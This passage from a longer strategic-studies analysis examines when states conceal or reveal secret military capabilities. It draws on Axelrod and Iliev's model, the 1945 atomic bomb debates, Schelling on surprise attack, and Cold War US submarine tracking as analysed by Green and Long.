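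An owner can also use a secret at lower stakes if it is likely to survive use. Axelrod and Iliev calculate that when P is 0.8, raising S from 0.1 to 0.8 lowers the best threshold for using it from 3 to 1. The owner should be more patient if a few rare events matter far more than the rest, as they do in international politics. If the six faces of the die are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the owner of the durable secret should wait for a 5 instead of a 4.

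A rival who follows the rule will behave predictably for years and save his surprises for the crisis that matters most. Axelrod warned in 1979 that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes become large. He also suggested that better tools for observation might create more opportunities for surprise and deception, perhaps because people who trust their instruments are easier to fool through them.

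### What the model leaves out

The owner in this model can use the secret or keep it, but he cannot show it to anyone. The secret earns him nothing until he uses it, so disclosure can never be the best choice in the model. Axelrod and Iliev leave deterrence to later research.

A simple way to include disclosure is to count it as another kind of use, with the deterrence it produces as the payoff. In the die example with the durable secret, a disclosure that ruined the secret would need a payoff of at least 3.4, about as much as an average roll. If the secret had a 45 per cent chance of surviving each use or disclosure, the threshold would fall to 2.6. This agrees with the bargaining example, where the defender gained by showing the weapon only if the challenger could not recover too much.

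Some capabilities lose little value when their owner acknowledges them. Mahnken gives the example of GSSAP, a group of American satellites that watch other satellites in high orbit. The US Air Force declassified their existence partly to deter attacks on American spacecraft. A rival that knows it is being watched may behave better, and the satellites can keep watching it after the disclosure.

Axelrod and Iliev apply their model to four cases, of which the most interesting involves no secret. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat after a collision near disputed islands. China, which supplied 97 per cent of the world's rare earth exports, abruptly stopped selling them to Japan, whose manufacturers needed them for electronics and cars. Japan released the captain within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production outside China.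 Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China used a long-lasting advantage too early and for too little gain.

China's share of the rare earths market was public before 2010, but importing countries did little about it until China showed that it would use its position. A rival may therefore ignore a capability he knows about and counter it only after a demonstration, so the owner sometimes loses more by using it than by talking about it.

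The Stuxnet case is less convincing. This computer worm disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant and avoided detection for 17 months. Axelrod and Iliev say that it probably had low persistence, because it needed four zero-day exploits, and that this explains why the attackers used it quickly. But they also report that other people rediscovered only 3 to 5 per cent of certain browser flaws within three years. At that rate, the chance that four independent flaws would all remain undiscovered for three years is above 80 per cent. Stuxnet's flaws may have been shorter-lived than those in browsers, but Axelrod and Iliev give no separate evidence of this. They explain Chinese computer espionage similarly, by suggesting that China may have expected low persistence or high stealth, but almost any decision will look rational if an analyst can infer the probabilities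 from the decision itself.

The model is more useful as a list of things to estimate beforehand. The hardest to estimate is G, the gain from using the secret. Axelrod and Iliev point out that Stuxnet's makers probably gave too little weight to the precedent it would set for industrial sabotage, because they did not expect the worm to escape.

### What surprise has achieved in war

A government that overestimates the gain from surprise will hide too much. Militaries value technological surprise highly, but Mahnken writes, citing the strategist Michael Handel, that it has rarely if ever decided a war.

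Wirtz (2024), in *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise*, explains why the effect of surprise tends to be short. For a time, the victim cannot respond, so the attacker can do things that would be impossible against an alert enemy. Then the victim recovers, and an ordinary war follows in which the stronger side has its usual advantages. New weapons have followed this course too. According to War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, the Army was unprepared for Germany's 88-millimetre guns and best armoured vehicles in the Second World War, but the United States had the time it needed to produce adequate replacements.

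Secrecy can also make a weapon less effective. Mahnken recounts that in the 1860s the French army developed an early machine gun, the *mitrailleuse*, in such secrecy that the army had little chance to learn how best to use it. The gun had minimal effect on the Franco-Prussian War of 1870.

Surprise at the start of a war is different because it usually depends on hiding an intention. In *Strategic Surprise—Always?* (2024), published by Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Azar Gat lists thirteen surprise attacks that opened wars or interventions between 1904 and 1990. Gat says the list includes every attempt, and all thirteen achieved surprise. Attackers can postpone if they suspect that the enemy is ready, which probably raises the success rate, but Gat still finds it astonishing that every attack that went ahead achieved surprise. Barnea (2025), in *Strategic Surprise*, replied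 that governments should focus on preventing such surprises instead of treating them as almost inevitable.

Achieving surprise was much easier than winning. Germany and Japan achieved surprise in 1941 and lost, as did Argentina in 1982 and Iraq in 1990, though Israel won quickly in 1967. These attackers mostly surprised their victims with forces the victims already knew about. Gat notes that before nearly all the land attacks, the defender could see the troops massing but took this for an exercise, a bluff or a defensive precaution. Israeli intelligence reportedly had a copy of Hamas's plan at least a year before the attack of 7 October 2023, but according to Wirtz, officials dismissed it as beyond Hamas's abilities.

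A state that reveals a weapon can still surprise its enemy by concealing when and where it will attack. It gives up the brief period in which the enemy would have no counter to the weapon, and most wars between large states last long enough for the enemy to find one.

This argument is weaker for a short war. A country that expects to win or lose in days may value a few hours of confusion more than years of deterrence. The argument is also weaker for the side that would lose an ordinary war, and Handel thought weak states were the most attracted to surprise. NATO may have been in that position in Central Europe, even though the United States was much richer than the Soviet Union.

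### The atomic bomb, 1945

The atomic bomb is the most obvious candidate for a secret weapon that decided a war. Historians disagree about whether it did, since Japan was already losing and the Soviet Union declared war on Japan two days after Hiroshima. But the American government had to choose between showing the weapon, hiding it and using it without warning, and some of its scientists set out the choice in writing beforehand.

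The physicist James Franck chaired a committee of seven scientists at the University of Chicago laboratory that worked on the bomb. At the start of *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), finished on 11 June, the committee estimated that the secret would last a few years at most, which is low persistence in Axelrod's terms. They reasoned that Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts of nuclear power in 1940, and that a country as large as the Soviet Union was bound to have uranium.

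Low persistence usually favours early use, but the committee worried that a surprise attack would also jeopardise the international agreement it hoped would prevent nuclear war. It thought that only a lack of trust stood in the way of such an agreement. If the United States secretly built the bomb and suddenly dropped it on a city, other countries would hardly believe that it wanted the weapon abolished. Franck and colleagues therefore proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of all the United Nations. America could then tell the world, "You see what weapon we had but did not use." The United States might still use the bomb against Japan later, with the approval of the United Nations and the American public, and perhaps after an ultimatum.

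The report, often remembered only as a plea for a demonstration, also argued for silence if an agreement proved impossible. In that case, it reasoned, the first explosion would start an arms race, so the United States should delay it as long as possible. American scientists were about to learn how to make bomb material from more common isotopes, which the committee thought could provide a substantial stockpile in five or six years. Meanwhile, other countries would be working from guesswork, without knowing that a bomb was possible. Whether or not an agreement was possible, the committee thought an early surprise attack on Japan was probably a mistake.

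Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June to present it to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. According to the Nuclear Museum, one of Stimson's aides lied to put him off. The question went to a panel of four leading scientists on the project: Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi.

In *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, dated 16 June, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) said that their fellow scientists were divided, but that they themselves could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". They felt obliged to save American lives, and were closer to the view that military use would also improve the prospects for peace. The Interim Committee, which advised on the bomb, agreed on 21 June. According to *The Manhattan Project*, it wanted the bomb used as soon as possible, without warning, against a war plant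 surrounded by other buildings.

The panel did not list its reasons, but members of the committee had already discussed a demonstration over lunch on 31 May. Compton later recalled the objections. The bomb might fail in front of the people it was supposed to frighten. If the Americans named the place in advance, the Japanese might attack the aircraft or move prisoners of war there. Even a successful test might not impress the military leaders who wanted to fight on. The United States would also have only two bombs ready by early August, so a demonstration would use half of them. Lewis gave his imaginary British committee much the same problems.

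These were serious objections to a demonstration meant to make Japan surrender. They do not answer Franck's argument very well, because his committee was thinking mainly about the Soviet Union and the years after the war. An explosion on an island might have failed to persuade Japanese leaders to surrender and still have made American promises more believable to Soviet leaders. The panel understandably gave priority to the war that was still killing people.

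It did try to deal with the Soviet Union in another way, by recommending that the United States tell the Soviets, France and China before using the bomb that the work was well advanced, and invite their suggestions for cooperation. The Interim Committee reduced this to advice that President Truman mention a new kind of weapon to the allies.

At the Potsdam conference on 24 July, eight days after the first successful atomic test, Truman walked over to Stalin at the end of a session and remarked that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. He did not say it was atomic or propose cooperation. Truman remembered Stalin replying that he was glad to hear it and hoped the Americans would make good use of it against Japan.

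Stalin knew much more than Truman realised. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory where the bomb was designed, had both passed secrets to Soviet intelligence. Marshal Zhukov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, talked that evening about getting their own scientists to hurry. Stalin therefore learned little about the bomb from the hint, though he may have learned something about Truman, who was still withholding the main fact from an ally days before using the weapon.

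On 12 August, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published an official history of the bomb project by the physicist Henry Smyth. The Smyth Report described the main ways of producing uranium-235 and plutonium but left out how to build the bomb. Its sponsors wanted citizens to be able to discuss atomic policy and project workers to know exactly what they could disclose. A Russian translation appeared in 1946. The report confirmed which production methods had worked, which could save another country from spending money on the wrong ones. But the bombing of Hiroshima had already shown the most important fact, that a bomb could be built.

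The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Franck and colleagues had guessed that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, so their estimate was very good. Their plan for delay looks worse in hindsight, because it relied on Soviet scientists not knowing that the bomb worked, and Soviet spies would probably have reported the first test even if no bomb had fallen on Japan.

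The American secret was thus nearly intact in Tokyo but badly compromised in Moscow, so a single number for persistence can't describe both cases. American officials lost trust by continuing to keep the secret from the Soviet Union, when much of what they were protecting had already leaked.

### Giving up surprise to reassure a rival

The hope of trading secrets for trust survived the war. The American *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) proposed that the United States disclose what it knew in stages as an international control system took shape. Other governments would need some of the information early to judge whether the plan could work. Staged disclosure protects the country that holds the secrets if talks fail, but it also leaves that country with most of its advantage while it asks others to accept controls. The Soviet Union rejected the version that American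 diplomats put to the United Nations later that year.

Disclosure can reassure a rival even without a treaty. Schelling's work on surprise attack in *The Strategy of Conflict* explains how. He imagines a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other is thinking the same way.

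Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, investigated whether this compounding of fears could turn a small initial chance of attack into a large one, even between rational opponents who understand their situation. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each of two states has a 2 per cent chance of attacking for reasons of its own, and fear adds half of the chance it thinks the other will attack. The first 2 points add 1, which adds another half, and so on, until each state's chance of attacking reaches 4 per cent. If fear instead adds nine-tenths of the other side's chance, the total is 20 per cent. In both cases, fear accounts for everything above the original 2 per cent.

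How nervous a state is depends partly on what it would lose by waiting. It has to act on doubtful warnings if an enemy's first strike could destroy most of its forces, but if they would survive, it can wait to find out whether the warnings are true.

Early disclosure can help here by giving the rival time to prepare. Suppose a state learns during a crisis that its enemy has bombers its radar cannot detect. An empty radar screen no longer means it is safe, and it has time only to put its forces on alert or strike. If it had learned about the bombers five years earlier, it could have dispersed its missiles, protected its command posts and rewritten its rules for responding to an alarm. The bombers would be less useful for a surprise attack, but the crisis would be less dangerous for both sides.

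Axelrod's model treats that lost usefulness only as a disadvantage. But much of it benefits a state that does not intend to attack first, because such a state is better off when its rival stops fearing a surprise attack. The rival has better reason to stop if it has been able to protect itself than if it has only a promise. It will also want to know what remains hidden, so one disclosure may not reassure it for long.

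If American planners had known that Perimetr gave Soviet leaders time to think, they would have had a little less reason to fear a hasty Soviet launch, and so a little less reason to consider striking first.

### When disclosure makes matters worse

Reassurance works only if the rival can adapt. A rival that cannot protect itself may attack while it still can, as Lewis feared the Soviet Union would if its submarines became easy to find. The Franck committee warned in 1945 that a country afraid of being "outnumbered and outgunned" might be strongly tempted to strike without warning, particularly if it suspected the United States of aggressive plans. A large American stockpile would not necessarily prevent such an attack and might be the reason for it.

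The danger did not materialise in that form. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years, and the Soviet Union did not attack to end it. It could not have done so, because it had no atomic bombs and no good way to reach American factories. It also had a huge army in Europe with which to threaten America's allies. Those years therefore provide little evidence of how a rival would behave if it had nuclear weapons and learned that it was about to lose the ability to use them.

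There is much better evidence that disclosure speeds up arms races. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) describes how the Soviet atomic test of 1949 came earlier than American intelligence had expected and helped push the United States towards thermonuclear weapons, which are far more powerful. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, the United States set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency to avoid falling behind again. The launch shocked Americans more because a country they considered backward had beaten them to it than because satellites had seemed impossible.

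Soviet leaders did not announce their 1949 atomic test, but American aircraft detected radioactive traces of it and Truman told the public. The Soviet Union still provoked the American response, without getting whatever deterrence or bargaining advantage an announcement might have brought. A government that hides a weapon to avoid an arms race therefore has to consider whether it can keep the secret long enough. If the rival is likely to find out within a year or two, secrecy mainly means that the government doesn't choose when the rival learns of the weapon, which may be during a crisis.

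## Countermeasures: the hunt for Soviet missile submarines

In the 1960s the US Navy learned to follow Soviet missile submarines through the Atlantic without their crews noticing, and it kept this ability secret for many years. A missile submarine is valuable mainly because the enemy can't find it, so the Soviet Union would have had good reason to respond if it had known. Yet by 1986 the head of the US Navy was saying in print that American forces would sink these submarines in a war. Green and Long use this change from secrecy to openness as their main case for explaining when states reveal secret weapons and when they hide them.

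### Uniqueness and responsiveness

In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long argue that a long peacetime rivalry can give states more reason to reveal a clandestine capability, though most earlier writing on secret weapons concludes that they have little reason to do so. In *Article Review 145*, an assessment of their work, Holmes (2020) writes that a state that looks strong in such a rivalry can keep its allies, win new ones and weaken the rival's alliances. It also has years to develop something else if the rival counters what it has shown.

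In Green and Long's theory, a state's decision to reveal or hide a capability depends on how hard the capability would be to replace (uniqueness) and how quickly and fully the rival would counter it (responsiveness). They expect a state to hide a unique capability from a responsive rival and to reveal a replaceable one to a slow rival.

The two mixed combinations are harder to predict. In the earlier bargaining example, the hidden weapon was worth 20 points, and the defender gained by revealing it only if he lost fewer than 8 of them to countermeasures. Suppose the challenger can counter a share r of the weapon's effect, and the defender cannot replace a share u of what he loses. The defender then loses 20 × r × u points by revealing the weapon. The table uses 0.9 for a "high" r or u and 0.4 for a "low" one.

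| Uniqueness | Responsiveness | Points lost by revealing | What the owner should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 16.2 | Conceal |
| High | Low | 7.2 | Reveal, but only just |
| Low | High | 7.2 | Reveal, but only just |
| Low | Low | 3.2 | Reveal |

If "low" meant 0.5 instead of 0.4, the loss in both mixed cases would be 9 points and the owner should keep the secret. So the theory makes firm predictions only when uniqueness and responsiveness are both high or both low. In a mixed case, an analyst could use it to explain either decision afterwards. The risk also differs between the mixed cases, because an owner who reveals a unique weapon to a slow rival relies on his forecast of the rival's behaviour, while one who reveals a replaceable weapon to a quick rival relies on his own engineers, whom he knows better.

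### How to hear a submarine

Radar cannot find a submarine deep under water, so navies rely on sound. Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, but the pulse also warns the submarine's crew that someone is looking for them. Passive sonar only listens for the noise of a submarine's pumps, gears, generators and propeller, so the crew cannot tell who has heard it.

As Long and Green explain in an earlier article, *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, sound moves fast near the ocean's surface, slows down in the colder water below, and speeds up again at great depth because of the pressure. Sound waves bend towards the slow layer, so noise that enters this "deep sound channel" tends to stay there and can remain clear for hundreds of miles.

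The US Navy laid cables carrying underwater microphones, called hydrophones, in the channel. *The Third Battle* (Cote, 2000), a history of the American effort, describes this Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS). The original arrays had 40 hydrophones spaced along 1,000 feet of cable, and their combined signals gave the direction of a sound. Analysts ashore looked for the steady low tones that rotating machinery and propeller blades produce. By filtering out other frequencies, they could detect a tone too faint to hear over the full noise of the sea. Early experiments without this filtering detected ships at roughly 100 miles, but with it the same arrays could sometimes detect a submarine across an entire ocean basin. In 1980, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The contest for undersea supremacy*, listening devices in Bermuda reportedly tracked a fast and noisy Alfa-class submarine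 on a run in the Norwegian Sea.

SOSUS could locate a submarine only approximately, so patrol aircraft and attack submarines had to search an area that could be very large. They often ended up chasing merchant ships or marine life.

A fairly modest reduction in noise can defeat a system like SOSUS, because the sound channel that gave it its great range also made that range very sensitive to quieting. A cut of 10 decibels leaves one-tenth of the sound power. In open water, sound spreads in all directions and its intensity falls with the square of the distance, so a 10-decibel cut reduces the detection range to about a third. Inside the channel, sound spreads mainly sideways and its intensity falls roughly in inverse proportion to distance, so the same cut could reduce the detection range from 1,000 miles to about 100, or somewhat more than 100 after accounting for the sound that seawater absorbs.

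The Americans knew this because they were trying to make their own submarines too quiet for SOSUS to hear. The Thresher class, which entered service in the early 1960s, carried its machinery on a flexible raft inside the hull so that less vibration reached the water. Robert Morse, the Navy's assistant secretary for research and development, told Congress in 1965 that there was "no real magic" in the technology. He expected the Soviets to take the same steps eventually, though he warned that the engineering was not easy.

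### Following submarines in secret

The Soviet Navy received its first Yankee-class submarine in about 1967 and the last of 34 in 1975, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Each carried 16 missiles, but these could not reach the United States from Soviet waters. Submarines from the northern bases had to pass through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to enter the Atlantic. The US Navy decided in 1965 to install SOSUS arrays in those waters.

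When an array detected a passing Soviet missile submarine, an American attack submarine could meet it and follow it, in some cases for its whole patrol. If the Americans lost contact, SOSUS and patrol aircraft could often find it again. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Change in Soviets' Sub Tactics Tied to Spy Case" (1985) reported that American submarines often followed within 200 yards. Navy officials believed that at this distance the crews could hear the missile hatches open and might be able to sink the Soviet submarine before it fired.

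The Navy took great care to hide what SOSUS could do. Cote compares the precautions to those that protected Ultra, the intelligence from broken German codes in the Second World War. Forces pursuing a SOSUS contact used only passive methods, so the Soviet crew would not notice them. Aircrews often practised on diesel trawlers, which sound much like a diesel submarine running its engines just below the surface. Intelligence officers were also reluctant to share SOSUS information with the forces that would need it in a war. This secrecy made training harder, as it had for the French army with its machine gun.

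The Soviets could still have picked up some hints. Morse had discussed American quieting before Congress, and in 1970 alone American submarines collided at least three times with Soviet submarines they were trailing. Moscow could guess from this that the Americans were good at trailing its submarines. Learning how far away the Americans could hear a submarine, or how often they followed one, would have been much harder.

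Green and Long's theory fits this period well. No other American system could listen to whole oceans. Project Artemis, a 1960s attempt to build one with active sonar, ran into serious technical obstacles. American planners also expected a strong Soviet response, and for about 20 years they kept predicting quiet Soviet submarines. As late as 1976, the Delta class embarrassed Navy engineers by being noisier than they had promised.

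The Soviet Union's delay in quietening its submarines is poor evidence that the Navy could have revealed more without much risk. Soviet admirals may not have known how much the noise helped the Navy find their submarines. A rival cannot respond to a threat it does not know about, so it may react faster once the secret is disclosed.

### The Walker ring

The FBI arrested John Walker, a former Navy warrant officer, in 1985. USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014) calls his spy ring the biggest espionage leak in the Navy's history. According to *Ultra and the Walker Case*, the ring enabled the Soviet Union to decipher secure US Navy communications from 1967 to 1984, including messages important to submarine operations. Admiral James Watkins, the Chief of Naval Operations, said in *Navy Says Fleet Code Breached* that these messages had helped the Soviets understand how American submarines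 worked and plan against them.

Soviet designers had emphasised speed for 20 years, but in about 1975 they began to concentrate on quietness. The Victor III, an attack submarine that entered service in 1978, was the first Soviet submarine to prove quieter than the US Navy expected. The Akula class, which followed in the mid-1980s, could elude SOSUS and was nearly as quiet as American submarines. One participant in the hunt for these later boats recalled that "the entire Navy had to deploy" to find and track one.

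Green and Long treat this as proof that American leaders were right to fear countermeasures. They say the United States took years to recover even some of its ability to track Soviet submarines. The order of events supports them, but the spy ring was probably not the only cause of the loss. Watkins said only that it had "perhaps" helped the Soviets close the gap faster. The Soviet Union also obtained advanced milling machinery from the Japanese company Toshiba, which let it make quieter propellers. The Americans had expected Soviet submarines to become quieter since the early 1960s, well before Walker began spying.

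The Soviet response was also slow, so the American advantage lasted for years even after a complete leak. Eleven years passed between the start of Walker's spying and the first Victor III, and it took several more to produce the Akula. A navy cannot easily quieten a submarine it has already built, and quietness requires great care from everyone who supplies a part. When the American submarine *Gurnard* turned out to be surprisingly noisy, the Navy traced the noise to many small imperfections in parts that the shipyard had not checked well enough, rather than to a single design fault. The Soviet Navy had more trouble enforcing quality standards because its shipyards belonged to other powerful ministries.

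Walker's spying may also have helped the United States by making the Soviet Union fear for its submarines without the US Navy having to prove that it could follow them. Moscow might have dismissed an announcement of this ability as a bluff, but it had more reason to believe messages that the Americans were trying to hide. The Americans, however, had no control over what Moscow learned or when.

### Soviet submarines stay near home

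The Soviet Navy also responded to the barriers in the Atlantic by deploying Delta-class submarines, beginning in 1973. Their missiles could fly between 3,500 and 4,500 miles, so the Deltas could reach American targets from the Barents Sea, north of Russia, or from under the Arctic ice without passing the SOSUS arrays. The rest of the Soviet fleet could protect them in waters close to home, which Western analysts called bastions.

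Walker's spying is unlikely to have prompted the new missile, which entered service in 1973. Designers must have started work on it several years earlier, when his spying had hardly begun. The U.S. Naval Institute (1985) published an analysis that gave two likely reasons for the new submarines and the way the Soviets used them: changes in American nuclear forces and the success of Western submarine hunting. Walker's information could still have shown the Soviet Navy how badly its older submarines needed to stay away from the barriers.

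American admirals disagreed about whether to go after the Deltas. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who led the Navy in the early 1970s, preferred to leave them alone and concentrate on protecting the sea routes to Europe. Others wanted to send attack submarines into the bastions at the start of a war, before either side had used nuclear weapons. Every missile submarine they sank would shift the nuclear balance towards the United States. The Soviet Navy would also have to keep its best attack submarines at home as guards, leaving fewer to sink Western ships. The Navy had adopted most of this plan by the late 1970s, and it became part of the Maritime Strategy.

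New intelligence helped the supporters of the plan. *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005) recounts that American admirals had long assumed that their Soviet counterparts thought as they did and would fight for control of the Atlantic. A few civilian analysts disagreed after reading Soviet naval writings closely. In the late 1970s the United States gained secret sources at the highest levels of the Soviet government, which confirmed the analysts' view. A 1982 American intelligence estimate listed the Soviet Navy's wartime priorities, with protecting its own missile submarines first and attacking Western shipping last.

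The Navy seems to have known what Soviet leaders feared, despite Lewis's doubts about how well Americans could understand them, and could use what Ford and Rosenberg call "perception management". Their evidence comes largely from former intelligence officers, who naturally thought well of their own work, and the sources themselves are still secret.

### Showing that the bastions were not safe

On at least three occasions in the 1980s, the Navy sent its entire attack submarine force to sea within days. Cote reports that these exercises were meant partly to influence Soviet leaders. In peacetime, 80 to 90 per cent of the Soviet Union's about 65 missile submarines stayed in port. If American submarines could reach the Barents Sea before the Soviet submarines left, they could wait outside the bases and attack the Soviet submarines as they came out, instead of having to search the whole bastion.

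Most outside analysts thought the Navy would fail, because the water in the bastions was too shallow for the deep sound channel and the newer Soviet submarines were harder to hear. Cote gives some reasons to think the analysts were too pessimistic. The smooth floor of the Barents Sea reflected sound well, and Soviet missile submarines remained noisier than the best Soviet attack submarines. The Navy never had to attempt the hunt in a war, but Admiral David Jeremiah, who was in a good position to know because he commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later said he had felt able to do "something quite serious" to the Soviet missile submarines at very short notice.

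Watkins described the strategy publicly in January 1986. He wrote that American forces would attack Soviet missile submarines during a conventional war, and that this would make nuclear escalation less attractive to the Soviet Union.

The article drew a lot of attention, but Moscow probably learned little from it. Perse (1986), in *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security*, reviewed what American officials had said since 1970 about Soviet SSBNs (nuclear-powered missile submarines). The officials had often implied that the Navy would hunt these submarines. For example, the director of naval intelligence said in 1977 that Soviet efforts to control certain seas no doubt came partly from the need to protect missile submarines from Western forces. Carter administration officials denied that they intended to attack the submarines, but Perse thought that Soviet readers probably did not believe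 them.

Watkins told the Soviet Union what the Navy intended to do, but he did not explain how it would find Soviet missile submarines, which is information Soviet engineers could have used. The exercises at sea gave better evidence of American ability, since Soviet observers could see how quickly American submarines left port, though not how good their sonar was.

Holmes similarly argues in his review that a state can show a rival what it can do while hiding the technical details, so it need not choose between concealing and revealing. For instance, a navy might show that it can hit ships from a certain distance without disclosing how its missiles find them. Green and Long also discuss revealing a weapon's effect without its mechanism, and use American deception about stealth aircraft as their example.

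Revealing what a weapon can do while hiding how it works is most effective when the revelation doesn't suggest a countermeasure. A Soviet admiral who learned that the Americans could hear his submarines would know he needed quieter ones, even if he had never heard of SOSUS, the US Navy's network of seabed listening arrays. By the 1980s, however, the Soviet Union had already started to build quieter submarines, so the Navy could advertise the threat without giving the Soviets a new idea.

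### Whether Soviet policy changed

In or before the mid-1970s, the Soviet Navy moved some of its best attack submarines from the Mediterranean to the western Atlantic, perhaps to protect its missile submarines on patrol there. In a worldwide exercise in 1975, it still practised cutting Western sea routes and operating in distant waters, but its later exercises concentrated on finding enemy submarines and protecting its own missile submarines.

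Most of this had happened before the American signals of the 1980s. The Soviet Union was responding to what it had learned from Walker, to its own experience at sea and to the opportunities that longer-range missiles gave it. American signalling may have persuaded it to keep its attack submarines at home. But if the 1982 estimate was right, Soviet planners may already have intended to do so, because they cared much less about attacking Western shipping than about protecting their missile submarines.

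There is less evidence that the signals made Soviet leaders more cautious about war or more willing to compromise. Bradford Dismukes, who circulated Perse's study within the Navy in June 1986, saw little reason to expect that anything the United States said about hunting missile submarines would cause "gross changes" in Soviet strategic policy. He reasoned that Moscow had assumed for years that the Americans would hunt them. However, this was a prediction, made only a few months after Watkins's article appeared.

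Soviet beliefs are the hardest part to establish. Green and Long wrote a separate chapter about them, *Signaling with Secrets*, in the 2019 book *Cross-Domain Deterrence*. Cote wrote in 2000 that historians lacked documents explaining why the Soviets acted as they did, and his own argument relies on Soviet exercises and deployments. Surikov testified that Soviet leaders doubted their forces could survive an attack. This is consistent with their fearing for the submarines, but he was talking about Soviet nuclear forces in general.

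Deployments are reasonably good evidence of fear, because a navy sacrifices a lot when it gives up other missions, but they are much weaker evidence of deterrence. A government that moves its submarines to safer waters may then feel secure enough to be less careful. If it still feels insecure, it may be tempted to fire its missiles before the Americans sink the submarines carrying them. Watkins expected the loss of missile submarines to discourage Soviet leaders from using nuclear weapons, but Lewis feared that a similar threat might provoke them. There was no war to test either expectation.

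### CANOPY WING and Korean Air Lines 007

Green and Long use two shorter cases to illustrate the extremes of their theory. The first is CANOPY WING, an electronic warfare programme that the United States allegedly developed in the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet military communications, including those that controlled nuclear forces. The programme was unique and might have been extremely valuable in a war, but the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily. By Green and Long's reasoning, this made concealment an obvious choice.

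*Stalking the Secure Second Strike* describes what may be the same work. American eavesdroppers reportedly found a flaw that would have let the United States stop the Soviet high command from sending orders to its missiles, submarines and aircraft. The Soviets apparently fixed it, but the discovery led to a larger search for similar flaws. The Americans also recorded the voices of Soviet ground controllers and could have used the recordings in a war to give Soviet pilots false instructions.

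Outsiders' knowledge of CANOPY WING comes from the intelligence service of East Germany, a Soviet ally. If its spies did discover the programme, the secret had leaked to the side that could correct the flaws. Green and Long say the Soviets may have corrected them in their nuclear forces in the mid-1980s. The Americans may still have been sensible to hide the programme, but the secrecy would then have protected it for only a few years.

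The United States hid this programme but had deliberately leaked its plans to attack the Soviet leadership. As with the submarines, it publicised a threat while hiding a means of carrying it out. Here, the threat also gave the Soviets a reason to look for weaknesses in their own communications.

In 1983 the Soviet Union shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a civilian airliner, and lied about how it had happened. The Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air defence communications to expose the lie, which showed Moscow that the Americans could listen to low-level voice messages. Green and Long suggest that the administration could accept this disclosure because the ability was useful but hardly unique. New procedures and encryption would also have been expensive for the Soviets, and their air defence forces were slow to change and powerful enough to resist.

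The decision fits the theory, but Green and Long say only that this "may have been" the reason. The administration also had an unusually good opportunity to embarrass its rival before the world. Uniqueness and responsiveness measure what a state loses by revealing a secret, but not what it gains, which changes from one occasion to the next. In Axelrod's terms, the stakes were high in 1983, and a government might have released the intercepts even if they had been harder to replace.

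The audience also differed from that in most deterrence problems. The United States wanted the intercepts to convince other governments and the public, and it did not need Soviet leaders to change their estimate of American military strength. The case shows that governments will give up a secret for political advantage, but it is not a case of deterring an attack.

### How well the submarine case supports the theory

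According to the summary of *Conceal or Reveal?*, the submarine case "confirms" the theory's predictions. The change from secrecy in the 1960s to signalling in the 1980s is certainly in the direction the theory predicts. The capability also became less unique. By the 1980s the Navy could tow long, sensitive sonar arrays close to the bastions and quickly place listening devices around them. It reportedly also tapped Soviet undersea communication cables. If the Soviets countered one of these methods, the others might still work.

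The evidence on responsiveness fits Green and Long's argument less well. The quieter Victor III and Akula attack submarines showed that the Soviet Union was finally responding, just as the United States became more open. Green and Long could answer that missile submarines matter more here, and that the Soviet Navy was slower to quieten them because it had trouble with its shipyards and the Soviet government had long favoured land-based nuclear missiles. This is plausible, but it depends on carefully choosing which Soviet submarines to count.

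Axelrod's model offers a simpler explanation. An owner who expects to lose an advantage anyway has good reason to use it while it lasts. In 1986 Admiral Kinnard McKee, who directed the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, predicted that American and Soviet submarines would eventually become equally quiet, and that "nobody will be able to find a submarine with anything" after that. On this account, the Navy became more open because its advantage was disappearing, and the speed of the Soviet response encouraged disclosure instead of discouraging it.

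The Walker ring also makes the case hard to interpret. By the time Watkins published his article, Walker was under arrest and American newspapers had described how closely the Navy followed Soviet submarines, so there was less left to protect. This cannot explain everything, because the Navy had adopted its strategy years earlier. Cote writes that the Navy first broke the ring in 1981, but the FBI did not arrest Walker until 1985, and it is unclear how much the Navy knew between those dates about what the Soviets had learned.

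The Navy may also have published the strategy to win funding from Congress. In the 1980s it wanted a fleet of 100 attack submarines, and a public plan to hunt Soviet missile submarines gave it a strong argument for them. If the Navy would have published the strategy anyway to support its budget, the publication is weak evidence that officials were weighing uniqueness against responsiveness. The theory may still be useful even if it explains only one of several reasons for the disclosure.

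Green and Long had also written about the submarine case, in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, before they published the theory. In a 2016 seminar, Long illustrated his propositions with various examples but concentrated on Cold War submarine hunting, according to the Center for Global Security Research's *Clandestine Capabilities and Deterrence in World Politics* (2016). It is reasonable to develop a theory from a case, but that case then shows only that the theory can explain the events it came from, and confirmation has to come from other evidence.

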